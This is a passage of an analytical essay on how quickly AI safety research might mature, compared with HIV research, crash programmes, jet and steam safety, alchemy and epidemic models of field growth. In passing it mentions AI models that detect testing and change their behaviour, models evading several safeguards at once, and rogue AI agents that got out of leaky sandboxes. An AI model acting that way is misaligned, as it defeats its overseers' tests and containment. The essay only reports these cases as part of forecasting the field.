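| Gap closed | 23% | 97% |
| Percentage points per hour | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Cost per percentage point | about $520 | about $190 |

People did better per hour and agents did better per dollar. The last part of a gap may be harder to close than the first, which would bias the comparison against the agents. But counting agent-hours as researcher-hours would still be a poor way to forecast progress, especially since a company can add thousands of agents overnight.

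Counting experiments avoids this problem but creates another, because agents repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods from their agents, but 98% of those for sycophancy relied on the same basic training approach. The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. If we counted experiments, these agents would appear to have done decades of work in days.

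The best unit depends on what limits the work. Counting experiments makes sense where a reliable score exists and researchers mainly need more attempts. Years still suit work that has to wait for people or events, such as passing a law, training inspectors or seeing how a more capable model behaves. Maturity depends heavily on work of this kind, so historical rates in years are more useful for maturity than for papers.

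### A subject that changes within months

AI safety researchers often finish a study after the developer has replaced the model, whereas scientists in most fields can study the same object for decades. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to Anthropic, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

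The turnover of AI models could limit how much reliable knowledge AI safety has at any time. Suppose researchers produce 100 sound findings a year, a new generation of models arrives every six months, and 30% of existing findings stop applying each time. The number of valid findings would level off at about 170, measured just before each new generation. A field with a stable subject, producing findings at the same rate, would have 1,000 after ten years. Counting papers wouldn't reveal this difference, because both fields would publish equally fast.

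Nobody knows how quickly safety findings go out of date. RLHF has remained in use through several generations of models, and the training methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on larger models. But the agents' solution to the weak-supervision problem didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from 7.2 million computer science papers, suggesting that researchers have less time to work through one set of ideas before the next arrives. The study treated a noun as a live idea if it kept appearing in at least ten papers a year, and as dead after three years below that level. New ideas surged after the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Both surges faded,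 the second more steeply. A noun can disappear because everyone takes the idea for granted, so this doesn't measure how quickly findings become false.

Flu researchers face a milder version of the problem. The virus changes so quickly that the World Health Organization recommends new vaccine strains twice a year, but manufacturers can use the same basic process for each one. A flu virus also can't detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as some AI models can.

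### A deadline that others set

If geriatrics had taken ten years longer to grow, many patients would have had worse care, but the research would still have been useful. Some AI safety results could be useless if they arrive after companies have built systems that people can't control. Companies decide how fast to build such systems, and governments can slow them down or urge them on. Crash programmes such as the Manhattan Project also had deadlines, but the government that set the deadline also ran the research.

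The deadline may be getting closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with access to internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

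Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A bottleneck could appear at any point, but even much slower progress would leave AI safety far less time than most older fields took to mature.

Automation shortens both the time safety research needs and the time left before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose that, at the old pace, the research needs 30 more years and the systems are ten years away. If AI triples both speeds, the research takes ten years and the systems arrive in 3.3, so a third of the work is done by the deadline, the same as before. If safety research speeds up only 1.5-fold because its results are harder to check, and the systems still arrive in 3.3 years, a sixth is done. A forecaster who adjusts the historical pace of research for automation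 without also moving the deadline will be too optimistic.

The two speeds could easily differ. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. If this is right, safety groups that use the same AI models but can't buy the same computing power will fall further behind.

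Unlike most deadlines, the one facing AI safety research is negotiable. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. A pause would help safety research most if researchers could keep studying the strongest existing models during it.

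### HIV as the nearest precedent

HIV research also had to move at a pace its researchers hadn't chosen. In May 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris reported the virus that causes AIDS. The FDA approved the first treatment, AZT, in March 1987. Effective treatment took until 1996, 13 years after the discovery, when doctors began to use combinations of three drugs widely. American deaths from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

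Urgency helped AIDS researchers. The US National Institutes of Health increased its annual AIDS spending from a few million dollars in 1982 to more than a billion by the mid-1990s, and patients' protests pushed the regulator to approve drugs faster. But the researchers also built on earlier work. A chemist had first made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, and Howard Temin and David Baltimore had discovered the enzyme it blocks in 1970. Counting from that discovery would double the 13 years.

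HIV also changes, and researchers found a way to cope with that. An untreated patient produces roughly ten billion virus particles a day, and the virus miscopies any given letter of its genetic code about once in 30,000 times. A mutation that confers resistance to one drug therefore appears many thousands of times a day. Three particular mutations would appear together by chance in about one particle in 27 trillion, which is why three drugs together kept working where one had failed. This worked because resistance to one drug often gave little protection against the others. Several AI safeguards used together would need the same independence, but a model that could evade one might also be able to evade the rest.

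AI safety differs from HIV research in other ways. Doctors could measure the virus in a patient's blood and know within weeks whether a drug was working, whereas AI safety has no agreed measure of whether a model's good behaviour will last. HIV treatment in 1996 came too late for hundreds of thousands of people but still saved those who were alive, while a late success in AI safety might not help. AI developers are also competing to build more capable models with the same tools that safety researchers use, and HIV research had no equivalent.

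Even within HIV research, the forecast depends on the goal. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later there was no licensed vaccine, although vaccine researchers had the same virus, many of the same funders and just as much urgency as other HIV researchers.

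## How do optimists and pessimists choose their comparisons?

An optimist about AI safety can cite the treatment that HIV research produced, while a pessimist can cite its failure so far to produce a vaccine. Anyone who already has a view about AI safety can probably find a past field to support it.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He used the phrase in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, later a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about whether advanced AI would act on its own or only give advice. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he admitted was unkind, Karnofsky had argued that software usually gives advice, just as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky answered that advanced AI would differ from Google Maps far more than Google Maps differs from other advice-giving programs. Companies have since built AI agents that act on their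 own, so advice-giving software turned out to be a poor comparison.

Yudkowsky defines reference class tennis as a dispute in which each person has a different favourite among many possible classes and cites it as if that ended the discussion. The case in dispute must also be less like the members of a class than they are like each other. This second condition is useful, but applying it requires a measure of likeness, and choosing one raises the reference class problem again. AI safety looks like the field of law and economics if we compare who paid for the early work, but hardly any field closely resembles it in how fast the object of study changes.

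One critic turned the charge against Yudkowsky, arguing that someone who rejects every reference class and reasons only from details has in effect put AI in the class of things best predicted from their details. The critic added that such predictions also have a track record, which is sometimes terrible.

### Criticism of the outside view

In a mailing list message titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that the outside view needs cases that are almost interchangeable, like repeated draws from one bag. He considered anything looser an analogy, and argued that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. The economist Robin Hanson (2005) replied that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. He suggested comparing Yudkowsky's own position to past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events.

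A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives an example of selective choice. The commenter asks why someone would use the trend toward more peaceful contact between technologically advanced societies to predict that AIs will trade with us, but not that aliens will be peaceful. Someone who trusts the trend should apply it to both cases or explain why they differ.

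In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had heard them use the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias and dismissing a claim because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the good results of reference class forecasting made the other methods seem more credible, though they have less evidence behind them. He still wanted people to use reference classes, but to call them that.

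Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that the new rule would change little, because people would relabel whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and keep picking the class that gave the answer they wanted. Another commenter hadn't found the term confusing and thought that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. They also warned that people who give up weak reference classes may replace them with their own theories of how society works, which would be worse.

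That commenter's best evidence was the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Competitors also had many reference classes to choose from, and the best still forecast well, so freedom to choose a class doesn't always ruin a forecast. But tournament questions usually resolve within a few years at most, and competitors learn from their scores, whereas nobody has forecast the maturity of 50 research fields and found out which classes worked.

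Stuart Armstrong's *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) explains how reference class tennis can end. Armstrong treats the outside view as ordinary induction, much like fitting a regression to past projects. It is mainly useful for revealing that a forecaster's model lacks a variable or that the forecaster is biased. Once people have a model that explains the outcomes, they no longer need to argue about which cases belong in the class.

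His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Schools that the government rewards for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Because we know the mechanism, we can tell when the law fails without debating whether one case is like another. A central bank, for example, can target a level of national output because no shoe factory is large enough to gain by distorting the figure.

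No model like this exists for the growth of research fields. The best substitute is evidence about one mechanism at a time. The antidepressant trials, for example, show what happens to published results when companies control access to data. Armstrong's advice is therefore a good aim for people who compare fields, but it can't yet stop them from disagreeing.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

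Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. That speed makes the Manhattan Project attractive to people who think money and talent could solve AI safety quickly. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) calls for a "San Francisco Project" that would gather "the brightest minds of our generation", and also cites Apollo and the Human Genome Project as inspirations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* concedes that the analogy isn't perfect, but proposes secure data centres, cut off from outside networks, where researchers could push large models until they fail.

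Both proposals aim to add features of the Manhattan Project that AI safety lacks today, so the absence of those features is no objection. A government could supply money, and perhaps access to models that companies now control, but it couldn't supply an equivalent of the nuclear physics that the bomb's designers already shared. The Salon article itself says that nobody has any idea how to align an AI with social values, which is very different from the physicists' position in 1942. Chris van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* takes this problem more seriously. It imagines a successful project and works backwards to what was in place at the start, including a fairly narrow set of concepts and tools that gave a broad roadmap.

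The bomb's designers could also find out early when they were wrong. In 1944, well before they had enough plutonium for a bomb, they measured small samples and learned that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for their planned design. They moved most of their effort to another design, and the test in July 1945 left no doubt that it worked. AI safety has no measurement or final test as clear as these.

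Bringing together brilliant scientists was a small part of the Manhattan Project's expense. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium took about 80% of the money, and the laboratory at Los Alamos about 4%. Large sums helped because the physicists knew what they needed to produce. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is computing power, but it is unclear which experiments would solve the problem even if researchers had plenty of it.

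People who cite these projects rarely mention crash programmes that failed. Germany never built a bomb, and all four launches of the Soviet Union's Moon rocket ended in failure. In 1971 President Nixon asked for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to conquer cancer. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Cancer research had government money and a deliberate plan, as Apollo did, but researchers couldn't test a cure as quickly or clearly as engineers could test a rocket engine. AI safety is probably somewhere between the two in how quickly and clearly researchers can test their work.

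Apollo also appears in arguments that have little to do with AI safety as a field. Chessen and Martell (2025) recommend it over the Manhattan Project as a model for an American programme to build artificial general intelligence, because Apollo involved the whole of society. A comparison that shows only what governments can do with enough money supports building AI as much as it supports making AI safe. Gibbons (2026) warns more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

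### Jet engines and other ordinary technologies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has compared AI with jet engines for years. In June 2023, he likened worries about advanced AI to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that nobody could answer then because nobody had built one, yet turbojets became extremely reliable. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version, set in 1920, in which he says safety comes from "a process of iterative refinement" that may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

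LeCun's comparison is good in one respect, because AI safety researchers, like engine designers, can test today's models quickly and repair many of the faults they find. But the designers worked with physics they largely agreed on, and crash investigators had legal powers to examine the wreckage. The comparison doesn't cover whether outsiders will get similar access to AI models. LeCun also says that if people find a system unsafe, they "just don't build it", which assumes that the company making the decision has no strong reason to go ahead.

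Jets also took longer to become safe than the comparison suggests. The engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937. More than 30 years later, flying was still dozens of times as dangerous as it is now. LeCun himself told TIME that the progress took "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and the magazine added a note that thousands of passengers had died along the way. Using his comparison to forecast when AI safety will mature gives about the same date as the pessimists' claim that demanding fields need 30 to 40 years. LeCun differs from the pessimists in believing that people will survive the mistakes.

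He has stressed different features at different times. In the 1930 version, he stressed that researchers have nothing to test yet, and in the TIME interview, he stressed long experience with real machines. By October 2026 he was blaming recent incidents with rogue AI agents on poor human oversight and design. He told Fortune's Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable" because the companies' sandboxes, meant to keep the agents isolated, were leaky. Later that month, he said that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than jets because it advances gradually in many areas, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

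These statements can all be true if progress is gradual and engineers learn from each failure, but they imply different things for a safety field. If it is too early to study a danger, adding researchers now is mostly a waste. If companies keep having accidents they know how to prevent, the field needs inspectors and rules more than discoveries.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can control it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a passage quoted by Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they say it would have been useful at the start of the Industrial Revolution to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

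Their main evidence concerns how quickly people adopt technologies, not how quickly a safety field matures. Electricity offers some evidence about how safety fields mature. Thomas Edison opened his first American public power station in 1882, and the United States had a national electrical code by 1897. Fire insurers helped pay for this safety work because they lost money whenever bad wiring burned down a building. They could also see the results of a bad rule within a few years. No group of funders has such a direct financial stake in the disasters that AI safety researchers most want to prevent.

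*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor choose their comparison. In its reading, they infer that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually, but gradual impacts don't establish continuity. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a model that does serious damage inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it.

### Alchemy, space probes and slow fields

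Yudkowsky and Soares use different comparisons for different difficulties in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" assesses how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence. The comparison to alchemy suggests that the companies have recipes and hopes but lack the theory a mature science would have.

AI safety resembles alchemy in more than its lack of theory. Alchemists often depended on a few rich patrons, and they could try a new recipe within days, which suggests that fast experiments aren't enough for progress. But alchemists failed to make gold from lead because no chemical process can do it, and a better theory would only have given them a reason to stop. Nobody has shown that aligning a superintelligence is impossible in this way. Alchemists also made real discoveries by accident, as when Hennig Brand found phosphorus in 1669 while looking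 for gold in urine.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare having only one try with launching a space probe, but the physics of spaceflight is well known, so the comparison lacks the feature they stressed in alchemy. It also fits a single mission better than a whole field. NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within three months in 1999, but every Mars mission it launched from 2001 to 2020 reached the planet and worked. Although each probe had only one chance, engineers could learn from a failure and try again with the next probe. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a failed superintelligence would leave no engineers to learn from it. If they are right, neither NASA's early failures nor its later successes are much evidence about AI safety.

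Their other main cases include the Chernobyl reactor, where a runaway reaction outpaced the operators, and computer security, where attackers look for the one flaw that the designers missed. So the feature they stress changes again, from theory to having only one try, and then to speed and a hostile opponent. This is reasonable if each case only illustrates one difficulty, and they argue that AI has all of them at once. But none of the past fields they cite had all of them, so the cases can explain why the task might be hard but can't show how often people succeed at such tasks.

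The pessimists who cite slow academic fields do offer a rate, but they stress another feature, the time researchers take to agree, and say little about tests or access. String theorists agreed on a framework much sooner, so someone listing fields to show that they mature slowly would probably leave string theory out.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which is new, has chosen a more hopeful academic model: cryptography. It wants to do for AI safety what researchers did for cryptography, by turning vague ideas into exact definitions and then building mechanisms with provable guarantees. The comparison assumes that someone can define "safe" precisely enough to prove things about it, as cryptographers did with "secret", but this is still an open question. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, itself fairly hopeful, expects AI safety to be more like nuclear or air safety than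 cryptography. It argues that most safety work consists of adding precautions layer by layer and rarely depends on one great discovery.

### A steam engine for both sides

Optimists and pessimists sometimes choose the same comparison, and the clearest example is Apollo. People who want a government to fund a safety project cite it as a reason for hope, while Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, uses it to warn how hard alignment could be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he used a diagram by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, which places the difficulty of alignment on a scale with five labels: trivial, the steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP (a famously hard question in the theory of computing) and impossible. Hubinger wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the problem is no harder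 than the steam engine and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks alignment may well be in the "Apollo regime".

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the easier comparison as a reason for pessimism. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. In the article's thought experiment, readers must build that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any mistake would kill them. Under those conditions, even a problem that engineers eventually solved would probably have been fatal.

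Commenters pointed out that "as hard as the steam engine" could mean either that alignment needs about as much work or that it goes wrong in similar ways. Olah's scale makes most sense as a measure of work, while the article's objection is mostly about how things go wrong. Two people could therefore agree that alignment needs as much work as the steam engine did and still disagree about whether it will succeed.

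*How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates, with the help of an AI model, that people spent 15,000 to 30,000 person-years on steam engine safety between about 1700 and 1900, and about 3.5 million on rocketry up to the end of Apollo. It estimates that AI safety has taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far. These are rough guesses, and the top of the AI safety range is more than seven times the bottom.

About two thirds of the person-years counted for steam went into inspecting boilers, which was possible because owners let inspectors in, sometimes as a condition of insurance. Optimists and pessimists both cite the steam engine without mentioning this access, though AI safety researchers are still negotiating for the same kind. Steam engineers also had many small explosions to learn from, and the theory of heat was well developed only near the end of the period.

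### Do better rules stop the game?

One remedy is to choose the features to compare before anyone names a case. The table is an attempt at this, and it uses the same five questions for cases from both sides. Each column describes a feature that AI safety has, at least roughly, so "yes" means the case resembles AI safety in that respect.

| Case | Built on purpose | Relied on a few private backers | Had no agreed theory | Needed private owners' permission | Had fast tests that were a doubtful guide |
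|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Apollo | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Jet airliner safety | No | No | No | Mostly no | No |
| Steam engine safety | No | No | At first | Often | No |
| Space probes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Alchemy | No | Often | Yes | No | Yes |

Checking each case against all five features makes it harder to praise a case for one feature and ignore the other four. The Manhattan Project and Apollo resemble AI safety only in their purpose, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI safety will move unless governments treat it very differently. Alchemy shares the most features with AI safety, but few people would accept it as a forecast, which is another reason not to judge a comparison by counting similarities.

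The wording of the features also affects the comparison. If the last column recorded only whether researchers could test their ideas quickly, jet engines would look more like AI safety. If it recorded whether researchers could survive a failed test, the entry for AI safety would depend on the point that LeCun and Yudkowsky dispute. People who agree in advance on which features to compare can still disagree about how to describe them, and each will know roughly which wording helps their side.

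Another remedy is to ask optimists for the most worrying fields they consider fair comparisons, and pessimists for the most encouraging. This should bring up cases that neither side would mention unprompted. But people might nominate weak cases on purpose. An optimist might offer alchemy, knowing that its goal was impossible, and a pessimist might offer jets, knowing how many passengers died. To discourage this, each side could be allowed to replace one of the other's nominations.

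Even if optimists and pessimists nominated cases honestly, that alone wouldn't make them agree. Both sides already use the steam engine and Apollo, and they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens after a mistake. Exchanging cases would at least reveal that disagreement sooner. It can't help with cases that neither side has heard of, and people who argue about AI in English mostly know the same famous American and British projects.

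Including failures changes the numbers more. If we add the German bomb, the Soviet Moon rocket and the campaign against cancer to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the success rate of crash programmes falls from two in two to two in five. Someone who compares AI with turbojets in 1930 should likewise consider the airship. In October 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard, and Britain gave up its airship programme. Airship engineers also had test flights, government money and accidents to learn from, but their hydrogen airships never became safe enough to stay in passenger service.

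The new rate still depends on who picks the failures and how they define them. Germany spent far less on its bomb project than the United States did, so the project may not count as a crash programme, and leaving it out would make the rate two in four. Cancer research missed its first target but has saved many lives since, and also counting it as a success would make the rate three in four. Failures that left no records can't be counted. When a field did fail, historians often can't say whether its problem was impossible or its researchers ran out of time, which is what someone forecasting AI safety would most like to know.

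## How far does the forecast move when the comparison changes?

The choice of past field matters only if it would change the forecast. Researchers have fitted the same model to the growth in size of several past fields, which makes them easy to compare. Nobody has done this for maturity, so a forecaster has to work from a short list of dates.

### Growth as contagion

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treat a research topic as something people catch from each other. They adapted a standard model of epidemics that sorts people into four groups. The susceptible (S) might take up the topic. The exposed (E) are learning it but haven't published on it yet. The infected (I) publish on it and can pass it on, and the recovered (R) have stopped. If N is everyone in the four groups, the core of the model is

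dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a group grows or shrinks. Λ is the rate at which new people become available, and β measures how often contact with a publishing researcher recruits someone. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and the average researcher publishes on the topic for 1/γ years. The full model adds a term for repeated contact between learners and publishers. That term was large only for research on prions (misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease).

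While almost everyone is still susceptible, each publishing researcher wins over R₀ = β/γ others. The table gives recruitment as a number of people a year for some fields and as a percentage of N for others.

| Field | Starting pool | Recruitment per year | Apprenticeship (years) | Time publishing (years) | R₀ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 7% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
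| Cosmic strings | 14 | 159 people | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 469 people | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 138 people | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 4% | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 103%, from 1990 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |

The last column comes from a separate rule that links each year's new papers to its new authors:

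new papers = C × (new authors)^b

C and b are constants for each field. When the number of new authors doubles, new papers rise 2.6-fold in quantum computing but only 1.7-fold in prion research. In quantum computing, b was 1.00 until about 1994 and rose to 1.37 after researchers had found useful algorithms and run the first experiments. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that heavy funding and media attention may also have raised b in the two technological fields.

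The model fits all six fields well, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model has nine adjustable numbers and the researchers fitted it to running totals of authors, which can only rise. For inflation, the best fit barely depends on the contact rate, so an R₀ of 64 means little. The article's text also puts recruitment in the two technological fields at 40% to 50% a year, while its table of results lists 4% and 103%.

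*Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (Kiss, Broom and colleagues, 2009) models how research on kinesin, a protein that moves cargo inside cells, spread from two disciplines to many others after 1985. The best estimate of the time a discipline needed to take up the topic was 4 years by one measure of fit and 15.5 years by another, which shows how loosely the data can constrain such estimates.

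### An emergency and a theory

H5N1 influenza and cosmic strings have almost the same R₀, but the two fields grew for very different reasons. Research on H5N1, a bird flu, grew rapidly after doctors found the first human cases in Hong Kong in 1997. Cosmic strings are thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. The physicist Tom Kibble proposed them in 1976, and no emergency drew people to study them.

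R₀ counts how many people each researcher wins over but ignores how long this takes. While almost everyone is susceptible, the number of publishing researchers grows at a rate r that satisfies

(r + κ)(r + γ) = κβ

With the fitted values, the number of researchers would double every 1.9 years for H5N1 and every 2.3 years for cosmic strings. If cosmic string theorists had needed an apprenticeship of only 1.4 years, as the flu researchers did, their number would have doubled every 1.1 years with the same R₀. A shorter apprenticeship can therefore make a field grow much faster even if the idea is no more persuasive.

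The starting pools differ even more. In the model, H5N1 research starts with about 9,000 potential recruits, presumably people who already worked on flu, public health or molecular biology. Cosmic string research starts with 14 and soon depends on the 159 people who become available each year.

AI safety has recently looked more like H5N1 research, because thousands of machine-learning researchers already have most of the skills that safety papers require and fellowships train newcomers in months. It was closer to cosmic strings research in its first decade, when the work was mainly philosophy and decision theory. A forecaster who picks a comparison to match the early field will therefore underestimate how fast the field can recruit now.

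Fields that grow in an emergency can slow down when it passes. Prion research expanded after the mad cow disease scares of the 1990s, but by the end of that decade it was underfunded and showing signs of slowing. AI safety could slow in the same way if public alarm faded, although its subject is becoming more important to industry every year.

### How fast does AI safety double?

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in

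ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Technical staff at AI safety organisations grew by 21% a year on the fitted curve, so their number doubled about every 3.6 years. Safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, which means they doubled in just under a year.

| What is growing | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 3.6 years |
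| Technical FTEs, first 2022 estimate to 2025 | 2022–2025 | 3.0 years |
| Technical FTEs, one consistent list | 2022–2025 | 4.6 years |
| Safety papers | 2019–2025 | 0.9 years |
| Safety's share of all papers | 2019–2025 | 1.4 years |
| Safety's share of all papers | 2025–2026 | 2.2 years |

The growth rate is measured from only nine papers in 2019, so a few more or fewer that year would have changed it. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, recommend models that include chance when a system is small enough for random fluctuations to matter. Starting from the 26 papers of 2020 instead gives a doubling time of 1.0 years, so the result is fairly robust. The slower growth in safety's share since 2025 is probably a better guide to the next few years.

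The contagion study's rule gives a rough estimate of the growth in new authors. The yearly number of safety papers rose 15.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. For that to happen, the number of new authors entering each year would have had to rise about 7-fold with quantum computing's b of 1.37, or about 34-fold with the prion value of 0.78. Both increases are far larger than the growth in staff at dedicated organisations.

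Past fields give a wide range of growth rates. *Quantum technology 2.0* (Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues, 2021) searched Web of Science, a large database of academic papers. The number of papers on quantum computing doubled every one to two years up to 1999, but every seven to eight years from 1980 to 2018 as a whole. Papers on climate change doubled every five to six years, and papers in the entire database every 12 to 13. *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022) counted quantum computing papers in Google Scholar and found steady exponential growth up to 2021, doubling about every 3.7 years.

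The next table starts from the 744 safety papers of 2025 and applies each rate for five years.

| If safety papers doubled as fast as | Doubling time | Safety papers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers from 2019 to 2025 | 0.9 years | 29,000 |
| Quantum computing to 1999 | 1–2 years | 4,200–24,000 |
| Quantum computing to 2021 (Google Scholar) | 3.7 years | 1,900 |
| Climate change to 2014 | 5–6 years | 1,300–1,500 |
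| Quantum computing to 2018 (Web of Science) | 7–8 years | 1,100–1,200 |
| All fields to 2018 | 12–13 years | 970–990 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 30, but the extremes are easy to reject. The highest is more than twice the number of papers the conferences accepted on all subjects in 2025. The lowest is already out of date, because two conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. Quantum computing alone gives forecasts from 1,100 to 24,000 papers, depending on which period of its history the forecaster uses, so the choice of period can matter as much as the choice of field.

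Counts of the same field can also differ. The network studies by Bettencourt and Kaiser and their colleagues counted 25,464 authors in carbon nanotube research in 2009 but only 4,190 in 2015, although the second count covered more recent years. For H5N1, the count went from 1,281 to 66,629. Growth on that scale in a few years is hard to believe, so the two studies probably used different searches or definitions.

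### How did earlier projections do?

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero staff at its founding to its 2022 size. He fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which gave growth of 28% a year and 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. The curve implied 484 technical FTEs in 2025. He later counted 620, slightly more than the 604 used above, so the projection was 22% too low.

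Most of the error came from starting the curve too low. It showed about 200 researchers in 2022, though McAleese had just counted about 300. If he had applied the same 28% annual growth to his count, he would have forecast 629, which is almost exactly right. That match is partly luck, because the 2025 list is more complete than the first.

The projection for organisations was less accurate. McAleese expected their number to grow by 14% a year, from 20 in 2022 to 40 in 2029, which implies about 30 in 2025. The later list had 68 active organisations, but many of them already existed in 2022. In both cases, a change in what he counted affected the result about as much as real growth did.

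Bettencourt and colleagues also used the contagion model to forecast that growth in quantum computing would begin levelling off within five to ten years, or by about 2018. Growth did slow in Web of Science, as the longer doubling times reported by Scheidsteger and colleagues show, but the number of papers kept increasing. The Google Scholar count shows no slowdown.

For the next two or three years, AI safety's own trend is probably a better guide to its size than any past field. An error of 22% over three years is small compared with the 30-fold difference between forecasts based on different comparisons. Past fields are more useful for longer forecasts, because they show that a doubling time of one or two years seldom lasts for decades.

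### How long until outsiders rely on a field?

To compare maturity, we need the date each field began and the date someone outside it came to rely on its work. The table below dates each field from its first lasting dedicated organisation, except nuclear risk analysis, which it dates from Rasmussen's study. Muehlhauser supplies the dates for bioethics and neoliberalism and the end date for law and economics.

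| Field | Start | Outside adoption | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Hastings Center, 1969 | 84% of US medical schools require a course, 1984 | 15 |
| Law and economics | Manne's centre in Miami, 1974 | 40% of US federal judges have taken his seminars, 1990 | 16 |
| Nuclear risk analysis | Rasmussen's study, 1975 | US regulator adopts risk models throughout its work, 1995 | 20 |
| Neoliberalism | Mont Pèlerin Society, 1947 | Leading economic outlook in the US and UK, 1980 | 33 |
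| Molecular biology | British research unit in Cambridge, 1947 | FDA approves insulin made by altered bacteria, 1982 | 35 |
| Boiler safety | Hartford Steam Boiler company, 1866 | Massachusetts makes a boiler code law, 1907 | 41 |
| HIV vaccines | International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, 1996 | Not reached | 30 so far |
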